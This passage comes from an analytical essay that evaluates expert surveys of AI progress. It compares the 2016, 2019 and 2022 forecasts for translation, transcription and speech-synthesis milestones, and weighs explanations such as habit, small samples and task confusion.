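Zhang and colleagues report a median of 70% for transcription in the same survey, which would lower the score to 0.20. Whether the forecast for reading aloud is judged to have come true doesn't affect the score, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

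Levermore's result for the whole list is more informative because it covers 32 milestones. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21, then tested whether different forecasts would have done better. Moving every date 1.5 times further away worsened the score to 0.26, and bringing every date closer by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31. So the 2016 panel seems to have judged the overall pace roughly right and had some idea of which tasks were easier. But these results also depend on Levermore's verdicts. Changing his mind on two milestones moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21, and he calculated that counting high-school essays as met would move it to 0.24.

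### Why did the 2022 panel give later dates?

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved four years later for translation and one year later for transcription and speech synthesis. Alexander's view is that people name a habitual number of years, whatever the current date. We can test this by comparing how many years away respondents put a 50% chance of each milestone in each survey.

| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2022 if the 2016 date had held |
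|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Transcription | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Reading aloud | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If people always predicted that a milestone was the same number of years away, the 2022 column would match the 2016 column. The columns are fairly close for translation. For transcription and reading aloud, the number of years halved, which is much nearer to what a panel that kept the 2016 date would have said. These two milestones don't support the simplest version of the theory.

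The change between 2019 and 2022 fits it better. Nearly three years passed, yet the predicted wait stayed the same for translation and transcription and grew for reading aloud. The 2022 test was also easier to meet, which should have brought the dates closer. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team reworded many questions, but the descriptions of the transcription and reading-aloud tasks are the same in both surveys.

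Alexander could reply that the habitual number fell from ten to five as the tasks began to feel easier. That may be true, but it would make his theory hard to tell apart from ordinary forecasting, in which people also give shorter times as a task gets easier.

His best evidence comes from other tasks on the list. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed and, according to his judges, met five new milestones. The panel's median forecasts for those five were between four and ten years, about the same as for other hard tasks. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the panel expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

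However, the 2023 survey is evidence against the idea that respondents always forecast the same number of years ahead. It came 14 months after the 2022 survey, so that habit would have made their dates about 14 months later. Instead, Grace and colleagues found that the average date for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier. People do change their answers after news as prominent as ChatGPT, but they seem to be much worse at noticing steady progress in a field they don't work in.

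Respondents may have had a stricter idea of good translation by 2022, though the text of the questions hadn't changed. Most of them had used neural translation for years and had seen plenty of its mistakes. Some would also have known about the dispute over Microsoft's claim of parity, and concluded that a machine had to do well on whole documents. This could explain why the date for translation slipped more than the dates for transcription and speech synthesis. But it can't explain much of the rest of the list. The date for folding laundry slipped by five and a half years and the date for beating the fastest runners in a 5-kilometre race by six, and it's hard to see how anyone's reading of "fold laundry" could have become stricter.

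**Confusion about finished tasks.** The list included tasks machines could already do, such as winning at poker, which the median respondent put in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task. If transcription was already feasible in summer 2022, the same confusion could have pushed its date later too. Alexander argues that confusion isn't the main problem, because the panel did just as badly on the tasks ChatGPT was about to do, which nobody had yet seen a machine manage. That is a fair reply, but those tasks aren't a perfect control. Under the feasibility clause, a task that a lab would finish within months was already feasible, so the correct answer for them was also zero.

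Zhang and colleagues' tables show that only 26 people gave dates for translation in 2016, 17 for transcription and 24 for reading aloud. For translation, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 12 years. With 26 people, the true median for the whole field could have been almost anywhere in that range, so a four-year slip may be partly or entirely noise, and a one-year slip certainly could be. The 2022 respondents were also mostly different people; Alexander puts the overlap at about 6%.

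Chance probably doesn't explain the wider pattern, though. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 forecasts and found that 15 had moved later and only three earlier. If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The tasks aren't really independent, because each person forecast several of them, but the split would still be unlikely by chance.

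Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the 2016 respondents the milestone questions again in 2019. In one test, those who gave dates named significantly longer times than before, while another test showed no significant change. So the makeup of the sample may not fully explain the forecasts either, but the 2019 question was also stricter, which could account for the longer times.

Habit and a small sample seem the most likely explanations for the slip in the translation date, perhaps along with higher standards. The dates for transcription and reading aloud hardly moved, but the panel should have moved the transcription date several years earlier. Confusion may have contributed, but most of these researchers didn't work on speech, and I suspect many hadn't kept up with it.

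According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its results could help separate these explanations, because transcription had met the full wording by then, so a median of several more years would be hard to defend as a forecast.

### Skill or luck?

The 2016 aggregate did well on these milestones, but answering "ten years" to all three questions would have done nearly as well. That answer would have been one year too late on translation, two years too late on transcription, and at least one year too early on reading aloud. The typical respondent who gave dates did slightly worse, with the panel's medians wrong by two years, two years and at least one year, respectively.

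The aggregate forecast was more accurate than the stock answer on transcription, equally accurate on translation, where both missed by one year, and less accurate on reading aloud. It correctly put transcription first, translation close behind and reading aloud last, an order that a random guess would have a one-in-six chance of getting right. Respondents to the 2019 and 2023 surveys expected reading aloud to come first, but it is the only one of the three milestones that machines still haven't met.

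Three milestones are a very small sample, and these three aren't independent. The Transformer made the Prague translation system, Whisper and VALL-E 2 possible, and all three tasks benefited from the same growth in data and computing power. If the Transformer had arrived five years later, the 2016 panel's forecasts would probably have been too early for all three milestones, even though the panel was just as skilled. If the correlation between the outcomes were 0.5, the three milestones would provide only about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

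The good result therefore doesn't show that the same researchers can predict when machines will outperform people at everything. Levermore warns that forecasters who are accurate over a few years may not be accurate over decades. Grace and colleagues point to signs that AI researchers aren't accurate forecasters in general, such as large changes in their answers when the same question is worded differently. A panel could predict transcription well and still give dates decades apart for two nearly identical questions about human-level AI, so one accurate date for transcription is very little reason to trust either of those dates.
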